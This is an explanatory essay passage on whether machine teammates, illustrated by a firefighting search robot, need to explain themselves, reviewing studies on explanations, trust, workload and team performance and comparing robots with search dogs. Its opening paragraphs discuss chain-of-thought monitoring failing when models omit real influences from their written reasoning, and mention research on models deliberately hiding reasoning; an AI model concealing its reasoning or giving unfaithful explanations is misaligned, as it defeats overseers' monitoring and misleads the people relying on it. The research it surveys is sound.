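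Even when a model must reason in writing to solve a problem, that writing can omit an important influence on its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex strongly influenced the answers, but the models almost never mentioned this in their chains of thought. Other researchers study whether models can deliberately hide their reasoning, but an explanation can omit the real cause without any intent to hide it.

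Models also need to write down less of their reasoning than they used to. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that the better a model predicted text after its initial training, the better it reasoned without a chain of thought. Some changes to the model's architecture had a similar effect. Later stages of training could give models more control over what they wrote in their chains of thought. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect indicators, but expects chains of thought to become less informative as models become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction is associated with more unwritten reasoning.

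A search robot running on such a model might turn away from a door without writing any reasoning. If the firefighter asked why, the robot would have to compose an explanation afterwards, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought the shoppers did. The firefighter could still use the answer as a guess about the robot's behaviour, but should not treat it as a record of the decision.

### Which uses need a faithful explanation

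*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes of explanation, including learning to make better decisions, checking someone's understanding, assigning blame and persuading. Plausibility alone is enough only for persuasion, and the paper argues that pursuing it in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

Engineers need to know the real cause of a fault to repair it. If a robot turns away because of running machinery but gives "Too hot" as its reason, they may raise its heat limit or replace its temperature sensor, and neither change will stop it from turning away.

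Blame also depends on the real cause. Suppose someone dies in a cool, loud room that the robot skipped. An inquiry that accepts the robot's explanation, "Too hot", might blame the officer who set the heat limit, when the fault lay in the manufacturer's choice of training fires. Jacovi and Goldberg raise a similar concern about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because the judge will mistake it for the model's actual reasoning.

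A team entering unfamiliar conditions needs faithful explanations for a different reason. The robot's past behavior is no longer a reliable guide to what it will do, so its partner has to predict its actions from the reasons behind that behavior. The factory search goes wrong because the firefighter bases the prediction on the wrong reason.

In a familiar fire, the firefighter can often manage without an explanation of the robot's actual reasoning. They need to know that the robot is leaving room 4 unsearched and going to room 5, and a well-tested rule can tell them which rooms it usually skips. Some explanations also work because they describe the building correctly. If rubble blocks the short corridor, reporting this justifies taking the long one, even if the robot chose its route for another reason.

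Designers who cannot find out why the robot turns away could therefore have it report only what it has measured and done: "Room 4 not searched. Temperature 200 °C." The firefighter would get a warning about the heat without being told that heat was the reason. In the factory, the same robot would report "Room 9 not searched. Temperature 20 °C," and the firefighter would know to look inside.

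## Whether explanations improve understanding, trust and team performance

A message such as "Room 4 not searched. Temperature 200 °C" may help the firefighter understand the search, trust the robot or find victims sooner, but it can do one of these without the others. A clear message may take too long to read, and a robot that sends many messages may seem more reliable than it is. Experimenters usually measure understanding by pausing the task to ask questions, trust by asking for ratings, and performance by time or score.

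Experiments with teams have repeatedly found that one of understanding, trust and team performance improved while another stayed the same or got worse. These results conflict with what people who argue for explainable teammates often assume, which is that understanding leads to well-placed trust and that trust leads to better teamwork.

### Building a house with a machine

In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) tested understanding and performance separately in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with them. A person and a software agent had to build a four-level house from 89 parts as quickly as possible. The agent fetched materials and made some of the parts, but only the person could build. The person could not send the agent messages but could always see the game from its viewpoint.

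The agent used two small decision trees, one to infer what the person was doing and one to choose its own action. Paleja and colleagues compared three displays. One gave no explanation, another showed the trees' current conclusions as short status messages, and the third showed the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and answered questions every two minutes. In the second, 30 people built the house alone and then with an agent, once for each display. They believed they were working with three different agents, but the program was the same each time.

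| Measure | Participants | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehending the agent's decisions | 48 viewers | Both kinds helped |
| Predicting what it would do | 48 viewers | Only decision trees helped |
| Building time | 13 novices | Status messages saved time, but decision trees did not |
| Building time | 17 experts | Explanations cost time |
| Opinion of the agent | All 30 players | Decision trees improved it |

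Players rated the agent as more intelligent, felt closer to it and considered it a better teammate when decision trees were on the screen. Yet neither novices nor experts built fastest with that display. A fire service that chose a robot by asking its firefighters which one they liked working with could therefore miss the one that helps them work fastest.

The split between novices and experts calls for some caution, because Paleja and colleagues chose it only after noticing two clusters in the times people took to build the house alone. Those solo times came before any teamwork, so the explanations could not have influenced them. But the groups are small, and a different dividing line might have given a different result. All the "novices" had also played Minecraft for at least 20 hours.

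The experiment also does not show that the novices worked faster because they understood the agent better. Only the viewers answered comprehension questions, because interrupting the builders would have disturbed their work.

### When reading takes longer than it saves

Paleja and colleagues suspect that explanations distracted the experts, who could already work out what a cooperative agent was likely to do. In support of this, experts built faster when the display left out the agent's guess about what the human was doing, but leaving it out made no significant difference for novices.

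The same message can help one person and slow another. Suppose a status message takes two seconds to read and prevents a misunderstanding that would waste 30 seconds. A novice who would misread the robot one time in ten saves an average of three seconds per message, for a net gain of one second. An expert who would misread it one time in 30 saves only one second, for a net loss of one second. A decision tree that takes six seconds to read would slow them both down.

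The Overcooked study by Fernandes and Sardinha, described earlier, offers weak evidence of a similar drawback. Players who received messages scored lower than those who received none, but a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time if the messages had no effect (p = 0.136). The 38 players rated their familiarity with video games at 8.1 out of 10 on average.

Players who received messages improved faster, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent, but the group with messages may also have improved faster because it started lower. The reported averages and rates of improvement imply that players with messages went from about 100 points in the first round to 128 in the fourth, while the others went from about 118 to 132. Four rounds of 80 seconds were too few to show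 whether players with messages would overtake the others.

Some players had little chance to benefit from the written messages because they were watching the middle of the screen and didn't notice the text below until late in the experiment. Speech solved that problem without significantly changing reported workload, but it came with the weaker bond described earlier. The weaker bond is the study's firmest result, since it remained significant after a correction for testing 13 ratings (p = 0.003).

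### Trust that changes while the machine stays the same

In the Minecraft experiment, more explanation improved people's opinion of the agent. *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels* (Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. Its 44 participants, most of whom had some experience in information technology, set up small computer networks in a simulator. Each participant moved the cables, while an AI teammate, played by a hidden researcher following a script, configured the devices.

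Each participant worked with two versions of the AI. One only announced when it started and finished a task. The other also showed its commands in a window and explained why it used them. Participants rated the version that explained less as more trustworthy (1.96 against 1.77 out of 5) and more competent (1.84 against 1.67). They reported no significant difference in how well they understood each version's actions. Whether the AI asked permission before acting also made no significant difference to trust.

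Hauptman and colleagues suggest that the extra messages overloaded people while they worked. Only 14% of participants asked the AI for further explanation, so most apparently felt they knew enough.

The ratings are strangely low, however. On this scale, 1 meant strong disagreement and 5 strong agreement, so an average below 2 means that participants thought neither version trustworthy or competent, even though a researcher was operating the agent from a rehearsed script. If the analysis had reversed the scale by mistake, the more explainable agent would actually be the more trusted one. Another team should repeat the experiment before designers rely on it.

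In both experiments, the agent was equally reliable in every version, so any change in trust came from how it presented itself. Unlike Mercado and colleagues' experiment with unmanned vehicles, neither can show whether explanations make trust better calibrated.

### A rescue with more or less dependence

The value of an explanation may also depend on how much the partners need each other. In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2022) tested this in a simulated rescue. Each of 72 people worked with a virtual robot, RescueBot, to find eight injured victims and deliver them in a set order.

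In one version, the person and the robot each had four victims to deliver to separate places, so they hardly depended on each other. In the other, they shared all eight. The robot could not carry critically injured adults or tell injured boys from girls, so it sometimes had to ask for help.

RescueBot behaved the same way for everyone but communicated in one of four styles:

- The *silent* robot spoke only when it needed help.
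- The *transparent* robot also reported what it was doing and what it had found.
- The *explainable* robot added reasons, such as "because it is the closest unsearched area".
- The *adaptive* robot gave most reasons only once, and sent only the most important messages when less than five minutes remained.

The experimenters paused each rescue twice and asked, for example, where the robot was and which victims it had found. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

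| Robot's style | Low interdependence | High interdependence |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | 18% | 56% |
| Transparent | 42% | 59% |
| Adaptive | 44% | 69% |
| Explainable | 47% | 71% |

When the partners worked separately, all three robots that communicated kept people much better informed than the silent one did, and adding reasons to the reports made little further difference. When the partners depended on each other, only the explainable robot kept people significantly better informed than the silent one. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because some of the questions differed. People in the interdependent teams, for instance, had to say which victims the robot could not carry, and even the silent robot's requests for help gave them a clue.

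People trusted every talkative robot more than the silent one, but whether a robot gave reasons made no significant difference to trust. People also left more of the victims they had found to the explainable robot than to the silent one. Reported workload did not depend on how the robot communicated.

Team performance did not differ significantly between the four styles, whether interdependence was low or high. But people who answered more questions correctly tended to perform better. Each extra percentage point of correct answers went with 0.27 more points on a 100-point performance scale when interdependence was high, and 0.10 more when it was low.

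If knowing more caused the better performance, the explainable robot's 15-point advantage over the silent one would raise a closely dependent team's score by about four points. An experiment with 18 people per style could easily miss a gain of that size. But good players may be better at both following the robot and rescuing victims, in which case explaining more would not help.

People may also learn about a machine by working with it. In another experiment in his dissertation, Verhagen reports initial evidence that people calibrate their trust in a machine more accurately when they carry out actions together with it.

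### Explanations that make wrong advice convincing

A persuasive explanation is dangerous when the machine is wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the studies most often cited in favour of explanations used AIs far more accurate than people. In one, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time, and people given the AI's advice with explanations reached 74.6%, still below the 87.0% the AI achieved alone. When the AI is this much better, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their score, whether or not they understand it.

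Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Those who also saw an explanation of that answer reached 88%. On the other two tasks, explanations, even those written by a person, brought no significant improvement over confidence scores either.

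The small overall difference combined two larger, opposing effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer helped people when the AI was right and misled them when it was wrong. If an AI is right 84% of the time, for example, a 3-point gain on its correct answers would cancel out a 16-point loss on its mistakes.

The book reviews were an exception, because explanations made people about 5% more accurate on them when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing these obvious errors taught them to rely less on the AI. People may therefore need some independent knowledge to resist a bad explanation.

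A firefighter often lacks that knowledge. If the robot reports "Room empty, I scanned all of it", the reason makes the report more convincing, but the thermal camera still cannot detect the person behind the glass partition. To check the report, the firefighter would have to enter the room, whereas participants in the experiment could read the review themselves.

The parallel is not exact, because a teammate's explanation of its own action differs from advice that a person can accept or reject. When the robot turns away from a door, the firefighter does not have to approve the turn, but does have to decide whether to rely on the robot's report about the room. Over-reliance on that report is just as possible as over-reliance on advice.

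Bansal and colleagues tested a remedy in which the AI explained only its chosen answer when it was confident, but also gave reasons for the next most likely answer when it was unsure. People agreed with the unsure AI less, but the team's accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI did not give people the right answer, and the AI was sometimes wrong when it was confident.

Telling people about the machine's general weaknesses may work better than justifying each answer. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), people predicted others' incomes with an AI's help. Information about the AI's performance improved their predictions, and explanations that conveyed its strengths and weaknesses made their trust better calibrated. This was again an advice task, but a firefighter could use the same kind of information, such as that the machine misses people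 behind glass, to decide which rooms to check again.

### What an explanation costs to take in

In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) list studies in which explanations reduced workload, increased it or hardly changed it. These findings are compatible because people have to process an explanation, but it can spare them the effort of working out the same information themselves. Which effect is larger depends on what the explanation contains.

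Sanneman and colleagues measured the trade-off using the *information bottleneck*, a method from information theory for simplifying a description while keeping what matters. It chooses a simplified description *Z* to maximise

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − β *I*(*X*; *Z*)

Here *X* is the full detail and *Y* is what the listener needs to know. The first term is the number of bits of information about *Y* that the description keeps, and the second is the description's complexity, the number of bits about *X* that it contains. A larger β favours simpler descriptions.

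Suppose the robot ranks four rooms by temperature, and the firefighter needs to understand the ranking. The two rooms on the left are at 20 °C and 200 °C, and the two on the right are at 40 °C and 240 °C. The robot could describe them in three ways:

| Description | Complexity | Typical error in temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate temperatures | 2 bits | 0 °C |
| Two cool rooms (average 30 °C), two hot rooms (average 220 °C) | 1 bit | 16 °C |
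| Left side (average 110 °C), right side (average 140 °C) | 1 bit | 95 °C |

The last two descriptions are equally simple, but only the division into cool and hot rooms is useful. A designer who shortens an explanation therefore has to keep the distinctions that the partner's decision depends on.

In one task of an experiment by Sanneman and colleagues, 51 people saw coloured maps explaining how much an agent valued each square of a five-by-five grid. Each map divided the grid into between one and eight regions. Some maps grouped squares of similar value, and others grouped them by something irrelevant, such as their column, which let the researchers vary complexity and error separately.

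Understanding fell sharply as the error in the maps increased. On a grid with randomly placed values, the correlation between error and people's ability to rank the squares correctly was −0.83. Workload rose with complexity on that grid (a correlation of 0.53). On another grid, where values changed smoothly, the rise was not significant (0.23), but it was significant in an analysis of both grids together.

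Participants had no time limit and no other task. A firefighter crawling through smoke has less attention to spare, so each extra detail is probably more of a burden. Designers cannot use the method to work out how large β should be in a fire. They would have to test that with firefighters under realistic pressure.

### Explaining less as the partner learns

A fixed amount of explanation will be too much for some partners and too little for others. RescueBot's adaptive style tried to adjust the amount by giving most reasons only once and sending fewer messages when time was short. People who worked with this robot answered nearly as many questions correctly as those who heard reasons every time, and reliance on it was higher than on the transparent robot. Hearing most reasons once may therefore be enough, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two rules.

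Verhagen proposes a similar division, in which a machine gives plain reports when its partner is busy and adds reasons when the partner has time or has misunderstood how the machine works. The machine then needs to detect which situation it is in. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes using physiological signals to estimate a partner's stress and workload, and adjusting the content, complexity and timing of explanations to match. According to the paper, most systems do not adapt their explanations in this way. The signals would be hard to interpret in a fire, because heat and heavy equipment also raise heart rate.

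The experiments on expertise offer only limited guidance on who needs fewer explanations. The experts in Paleja and colleagues' study were good at Minecraft, but none of the players had encountered the agent before. Similarly, a veteran firefighter working with a new robot knows how fires behave and needs no explanation of why a hot room is dangerous, but may not know that the robot cannot see through glass. How much the robot explains about a subject should depend on what its partner knows about that subject, rather than on years of service.

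Letting the firefighter ask is simpler, as long as the robot still reports, without being asked, anything that would change the firefighter's plan, such as a room left unsearched. One Overcooked player wanted the agent to say "Get out the way" instead of announcing that it was trying to serve a plate. The player had to work out what to do from a message about the agent's goal.

Long explanations may still help people who have time to study them. In the Minecraft and network experiments, the decision trees and commands appeared while people were trying to work. The same trees improved prediction among viewers who had nothing else to do. A firefighter might therefore benefit from studying the robot's rules in training and hearing only short reports in the corridor, which is roughly what the National Academies committee recommended. This is an inference, because none of these experiments compared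 the same explanation before, during and after the work.

### A robot in a mock fire

Verhagen also tested a physical robot in a small mock-up of a burning building, with cardboard boxes for walls and waste bins with sad faces for victims. A blurred camera image imitated smoke. Participants searched the building in two ways. In one, they steered the robot with a joystick. In the other, they picked one of three destinations the robot suggested, and it drove there by itself. A map and a chart showed why the robot favoured some places over others.

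Four people tried both systems in person. Half of them said they had not really used the chart. The table gives the median results.

| | Joystick | Robot with suggestions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 3 | 0.5 |
| Rooms explored | 87.5% | 37.5% |
| Victims found | 75% | 33% |

The participants nevertheless appreciated the more autonomous robot, mainly because steering by joystick was frustrating. Another 26 people, who only watched videos of the two systems, preferred the joystick, rated it as easier to use and thought it would demand less of the operator. They trusted both robots about equally. A firefighting expert who watched the same videos agreed with the people who had driven the robots, though he wanted the option of taking over manually.

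This trial can't show whether explanations helped. The second system was both more autonomous and more explainable, so either change could account for any difference. With four participants, even the large gap in victims found may be due to chance. To isolate the effect of the explanations, Verhagen would have to compare the same autonomous robot with and without them. The interface already let users hide some of the explanatory details, so this would take little extra engineering.

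The disagreement between drivers and viewers matters for other research too, because much of the evidence on which explanations people like comes from participants who read a scenario or watch a recording. These participants can judge whether an explanation is clear, but they don't experience needing one while steering around an obstacle.

### What hundreds of experiments add

The largest survey of the evidence seems more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would do better than about 70% of those without it. The gain was larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

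Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In these, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two partners working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar shortfall of 0.23 standard deviations in earlier experiments, mostly with other kinds of AI.

The larger gain with explanations is consistent with what Bansal and colleagues found. If the AI is better than the person at the task, an explanation that makes people more willing to agree with it will improve on what they do alone, even if it doesn't help them notice the AI's mistakes. The link between explanations and larger gains is also only a correlation across different experiments, and it may reflect other differences between AI systems that explain themselves and those that don't.

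Dividing the work between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons. The team in the corridor already divides its work, with the robot searching and the firefighter opening doors. But neither partner can rescue a victim alone, so there is no sensible solo score to compare with the team's.

The analysis also excluded AIs that followed simple rules or had a hidden human operator, so it would leave out the Minecraft agent, RescueBot and the AI in the network task. It therefore adds little to what those experiments show about autonomous teammates.

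### What short games leave untested

Most of these experiments used machines that rarely did anything surprising. Paleja and colleagues ran a pilot with 30 people to make their agent as cooperative as possible. RescueBot was slow but never misidentified a victim. Harbers and colleagues suspected that there was also too little surprising behavior in their block-delivery task. A fair test would include a robot that sometimes acts for reasons its partner would not guess, such as when it turns away from a door.

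The tasks were also short. Each RescueBot mission lasted at most ten minutes, and Overcooked took little more than five minutes in total. A firefighter may work with the same robot for years. Explanations that slow the team down in the first week could improve the firefighter's mental model of the robot, so that fewer explanations are needed later. The firefighter might also learn to ignore them. An experiment that ends after an hour cannot show which of these outcomes would occur.

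Real robot teams face further difficulties that games leave out. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review, points to unreliable communication, uncertainty and the transfer of control between person and machine. For example, if the radio cuts out halfway through "Room 4 not searched", the firefighter might hear only "Room 4", a problem that participants in the on-screen studies did not face. The review also warns that people may become worse at detecting and correcting failures as their machine partners become more autonomous.

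Average scores are also a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose an explanation adds two seconds per room but prevents a death in one search out of 200. The 30 people in the second Minecraft experiment completed 90 houses with the agent. If they had carried out 90 such searches, there would have been a 64% chance that the fatal situation never came up. In that case, the experimenters would have recorded only the delay and probably concluded that the explanation was a hindrance.

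Researchers could avoid this by staging the dangerous situation. They could place a dummy behind a glass partition, let the robot report the room as empty, and count how many firefighters check it with and without an explanation. To measure unnecessary repeat searches as well, they would need to include enough rooms that really are empty.

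## Whether a machine can be a good teammate without explaining itself

Someone who claims that explainability is required in a machine teammate could mean any of three things:

- A machine has to explain itself to count as a teammate. Otherwise it is only a tool.
- A machine has to explain itself for the team to perform well. Otherwise people will coordinate badly with it.
- A machine has to explain itself before anyone may deploy it, however well it performs.

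A machine could meet one of these standards and fail another. A silent robot might help a crew find every victim, and a fire service could still refuse to use it because nobody could explain its mistakes. Permission to deploy depends on responsibility and law, whereas the other two depend on what teamwork requires.

### Counting as a teammate

Definitions of a team rarely require its members to explain themselves. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023) uses a standard definition of a team as two or more people with a common goal and specific roles. Read literally, this excludes every machine, even one that explains itself perfectly. In *Birds of a Different Feather Flock Together*, Cohen, Grimm and colleagues (2025) treat qualities such as a shared identity as matters of degree, so they can count a guide dog as a team member. Lyons and colleagues do require that a machine's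 partner be able to understand its intent, but a partner can understand intent without an explanation.

*Ten challenges for making automation a team player* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) comes closest to proposing a duty to explain. It argues that people who work together enter into a "Basic Compact", a mostly unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals, repair misunderstandings and signal before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to warn others not to count on the usual behaviour, without giving a reason. A robot likewise keeps this part of the compact if it radios "Stopping search" as its battery runs down, and breaks it if it leaves without signalling. A teammate therefore has to tell its partners that it is stopping, but doesn't have to explain why.

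### The argument from coordination

The claim that teams need explanations to perform well rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Teammates must be able to predict and direct one another.
2. Predicting an autonomous machine takes an understanding of its intentions and limits.
3. Only explanations supply that understanding.

If all three are true, a machine that does not explain itself will be a poor teammate.

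The first premise has a long history in automation research. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two basic requirements: people must be able to see what a machine is doing and to redirect it. Klein and colleagues added that teammates must be able to predict each other. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) based a design method on all three requirements.

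| Requirement | Meaning | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Partners can see the relevant facts about each other's status and knowledge | The firefighter can tell that the robot has left room 4 |
| Predictability | Partners can rely on each other's actions when planning their own | The firefighter expects the robot in room 5 and goes to room 6 |
| Directability | Partners can influence each other through orders, suggestions or warnings | The firefighter can send the robot back to room 4 |

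Each requirement applies to both teammates, so the robot should also be able to anticipate the firefighter. None of the requirements mentions reasons. Johnson and colleagues expect predictability to come from sources such as advance agreements and simple models that people learn in training. They support the first premise without committing to the third.

The conclusion also depends on what counts as an explanation. In the broad sense, a machine is explainable if it gives its partners the understanding their work needs, by whatever means. The argument is then almost trivially sound, and a robot whose movements are easy to read could meet the requirement. The disputed claim is the narrower one that a machine must convey why or how it acts.

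### Loosely connected work

If the firefighter takes the ground floor and the robot takes the floor above, neither has to predict much about the other. The firefighter needs to know which floor the robot has and when it has finished.

But even loosely connected partners can help each other. Johnson and colleagues distinguish hard dependencies, where one party lacks something the task requires, from soft ones, where helping is optional but makes the work faster or safer, such as telling someone "I'm running late" or "Watch your step". A robot that finds the stairs burning should warn the firefighter, even though each could search a floor alone. Johnson and colleagues have observed that great teams often differ from good ones in how well they manage soft dependencies. This is their impression rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a robot working alone upstairs should still tell its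 partner some of what it finds.

The first premise holds in the shared corridor, where the robot finds victims and the firefighter carries them out. Even there, Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough observability, predictability and directability rather than as much as possible, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

### A long track record

Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust in an opaque machine depends more on familiarity than on transparency. People often predict things they cannot explain. Tank commanders, for example, sometimes feel that something is wrong with their vehicle. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Wood wants soldiers who work with opaque AI to think of themselves as its handlers rather than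 its users.

However, people can trust a teammate without being able to predict what it will do. Wood concedes in a footnote that owners are not always good at predicting their pets, and that prediction takes at least some technical knowledge. This weakens the case for familiarity, because the firefighter needs to know what the robot will do, not just feel comfortable with it.

A firefighter would have to watch the robot for a long time to rule out rare exceptions to its usual behavior. Suppose the robot has come to 60 rooms above 150 °C and turned away from all of them. With 95% confidence, the firefighter can rule out only an exception rate above about 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 such rooms without an exception, and 0.1% takes about 3,000. At 20 hot rooms in each weekly training session, that means three weeks of watching for the 5% rate, 15 weeks for 1% and nearly three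 years for 0.1%.

The robot can convey the same rule in seconds with the message "I turn back above 150 °C", but somebody still has to check that this is true. An engineer can look up the limit if it is written in the robot's program. If the robot learned its behaviour, confirming the message by experiment takes about as many trials as learning the rule by watching.

A track record can therefore replace an explanation when the behaviour is common and the conditions are familiar. A defender of the argument might reply that a firefighter who knows the robot's record has come to understand its limits, as the second premise requires. That is reasonable, but then the firefighter has gained the understanding without an explanation, so the third premise is false.

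### Search dogs and their handlers

A search dog cannot explain to its handler why it has stopped at a heap of rubble, but rescue services still send dogs and handlers into disaster areas together. *Human-Animal Teams As An Analog For Future Human-Robot Teams* (Phillips, Ososky et al., 2012) proposed such partnerships as a guide for designing robots. *Explainable AI, Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming* (Steinberg, 2019) put falconry and working dogs on the same spectrum as expert human teams, whose members also need less explicit communication.

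Handlers have several substitutes for explanation, and each has a counterpart for the robot.

| Substitute | With a dog | With the search robot |
|---|---|---|
| Practice together | The handler learns the small changes in behaviour that come before an alert | The firefighter learns that the robot slows down before it gives up on a room |
| Legible behaviour | The dog barks or sits when it finds a scent | The robot turns its camera towards the door it will try next |
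| Fixed procedures | A guide dog stops, and its owner checks for an obstacle | The robot marks a skipped door, and the firefighter treats the room as unsearched |
| Prior testing | Assessors certify the dog and handler as a pair | The fire service tests the robot in smoke before using it |

Much of the evidence comes from dogs that detect explosives. For *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) surveyed and interviewed the dogs' handlers in the United States. Nine in ten survey respondents trained for more than four hours a week. One handler had learned that "you trained for the alert, but then you read the change", meaning the dog's trained signal is only part of what a handler must notice. According to *You Are Not My Handler!*, handlers who fail to recognise a dog's subtle working behaviours typically miss targets.

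This knowledge does not transfer easily to another handler. One of the handlers interviewed said that a gun fires the same way for anyone, but a dog does not give a new handler its full effort. *Exploring the Handler-Dog Connection within a University-Based Animal-Assisted Activity* cites a study in which detection was slower when a dog worked with someone unfamiliar. In *What Makes Canine Search and Rescue Successful?*, dogs that spent more time alone at home performed worse in searches, though owners who are often away may also train less. An expert quoted in *Expert Perspectives on the Performance of Explosive Detection Canines* insists on testing dog and handler together, and warns that the dog is of no use unless the team is qualified.

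These partnerships show that a team can get the understanding it needs without explanations, but the substitutes are not always as good. When a guide dog stops, its blind owner has to find out whether the cause is a wall, a stair or something else, which can be slow and risky. Cohen and colleagues propose adding a camera and software that would announce the cause. Guide dogs and their owners already work well together without it, but the announcement would spare the owner an awkward search with a hand or foot.

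Closeness can also distort what the dog contributes. Sucher and colleagues cite research in which handlers' expectations led to false alerts, and *You Are Not My Handler!* notes that dogs may trust human cues over their own noses. A dog that picks up its handler's suspicion may give an alert that seems to confirm it, and the handler cannot ask what the dog smelled. Trainers counter this by hiding targets without telling the handler where they are. The firefighter's robot, by contrast, can report a temperature unaffected by the firefighter's hopes.

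### How far the comparison with dogs goes

*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* calls the direct comparison of living species with technology a "false equivalence", partly because machines have nothing to lose. In practice, a frightened dog may hesitate at the edge of a hole in the floor, and its handler will notice, but a robot will hesitate only if its design or training makes it do so.

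*Human-Animal Teaming as a Model for Human-AI-Robot Teaming* argues that people recognise an animal's limits more easily than a robot's because most of them have far more experience with animals. The paper offers this as a reason to model robots on animals. It is equally a reason to expect a firefighter to need more help with a robot than with a dog, at least until robots resemble animals closely enough for the same intuitions to work.

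Wood acknowledges that dogs and AI systems fail differently. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, and AI systems because of programming errors, bad training data or enemy interference, so a handler has to learn different warning signs. Wood proposes involving handlers while the machine is still in training and encouraging them to trick or break it. A firefighter, for example, might try to fool a robot with mirrors, blankets and hot pipes. The advice is sensible, but Wood only sketches it and reports no experiment on whether handlers trained this way predict machines better.

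Familiarity can also make people too attached to a machine. Wood retells a news report about a soldier who ran 164 feet (50 metres) under machine-gun fire to retrieve a bomb-disposal robot. A fire service that sends a robot into the hottest rooms to keep people out gains nothing if a firefighter then goes in after it. Wood suggests pairing people with a particular AI program that can move to new hardware, so that they can abandon a robot without losing the partner they know.

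### Cooperating with strangers in silence

Some game-playing agents work well with people even without a shared history. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents for the cooking game Overcooked with a varied set of artificial partners, including unskilled ones saved from early stages of training. When these agents played with people they had never met, they scored higher than agents that had trained only with copies of themselves, though the two players had no way to talk. In the later Overcooked study by Fernandes and Sardinha, players who received no messages did at least as well as those who received them.

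In these games, the agent does much of the adapting. An agent that has practised with many kinds of partner can adjust to whatever a person does, so the person has less to predict. This also weakens the first premise somewhat, because one side's skill at adapting can partly make up for the other side's ignorance.

But the players could see the whole kitchen and each other's every move, there were few recipes, and a mistake set them back a few seconds. The firefighter may not see the robot at all in the smoke. Klein and colleagues also warn that adaptability can make a machine less predictable. The more it adjusts to its operator's working style, the more reluctant the operator may be to adjust in return, because the changes are confusing. For example, the robot might start taking the left-hand rooms because the firefighter seems to prefer the right. If the firefighter then changes sides to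 accommodate the robot, both could end up on the same side.

### Where the substitutes run out

New situations weaken every substitute for explanation that depends on past experience. Sucher and colleagues describe a dog that alerted to an item it had never encountered, perhaps because unusual things had so often led to a reward in training. Dogs trained on one version of an explosive may also miss a modified one. Wood accepts that new environments will always be difficult for AI, and adds that people who know a system well also know they can't be sure of it there. They can hold the robot back, but the team then loses its help in the unfamiliar building, where it might have been most useful. The firefighter could learn from the robot's explanation whether holding it back is necessary, provided the explanation gives the robot's actual reason, which was hard to establish in the noisy factory.

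Unfamiliar partners have no shared practice to draw on. Cohen and colleagues note that airport dog handlers often work only with specific dogs, while X-ray operators rotate between machines. Fire crews change with every shift, so a fire service needs robots that, like X-ray machines, don't depend on a particular partner. According to Klein and colleagues, organisations with high staff turnover make up for missing experience with explicit procedures. These can work well, but only in situations someone has foreseen.

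Testing helps more with robots than with dogs because many robots can run the same software. Thirty robots could split the 3,000 test rooms, at 100 rooms each, and every crew could use the result, whereas certifying one dog reveals little about the next. But as Wood points out, when machines are uniform, one fault can affect them all.

A system that changes by learning can make its partner's experience with it obsolete. Some guide dogs become more prone to pulling, and trainers teach handlers to expect and counter this. With a firefighting robot, notices and regular retesting can cover changes between fires. If the robot learns during a fire, there is no time to retest, so it would have to report any change that affects its partner.

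The case for explanation is strongest when the team must repair a failure on the spot. Klein and colleagues describe automation that compensates for ice on an aircraft's wing without the crew noticing. The automation keeps the aircraft level until it nears the limits of what it can correct, and the crew may then take over too late or unprepared. The search robot could similarly correct for a slipping track until it stops halfway up the stairs.

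Suppose the firefighter knows of three equally likely causes, each with a different remedy that takes 20 seconds. Trying the remedies in random order takes 40 seconds on average. If the robot correctly reports "Left track jammed", the repair takes 20 seconds. Earlier testing cannot establish which of the three causes has just occurred.

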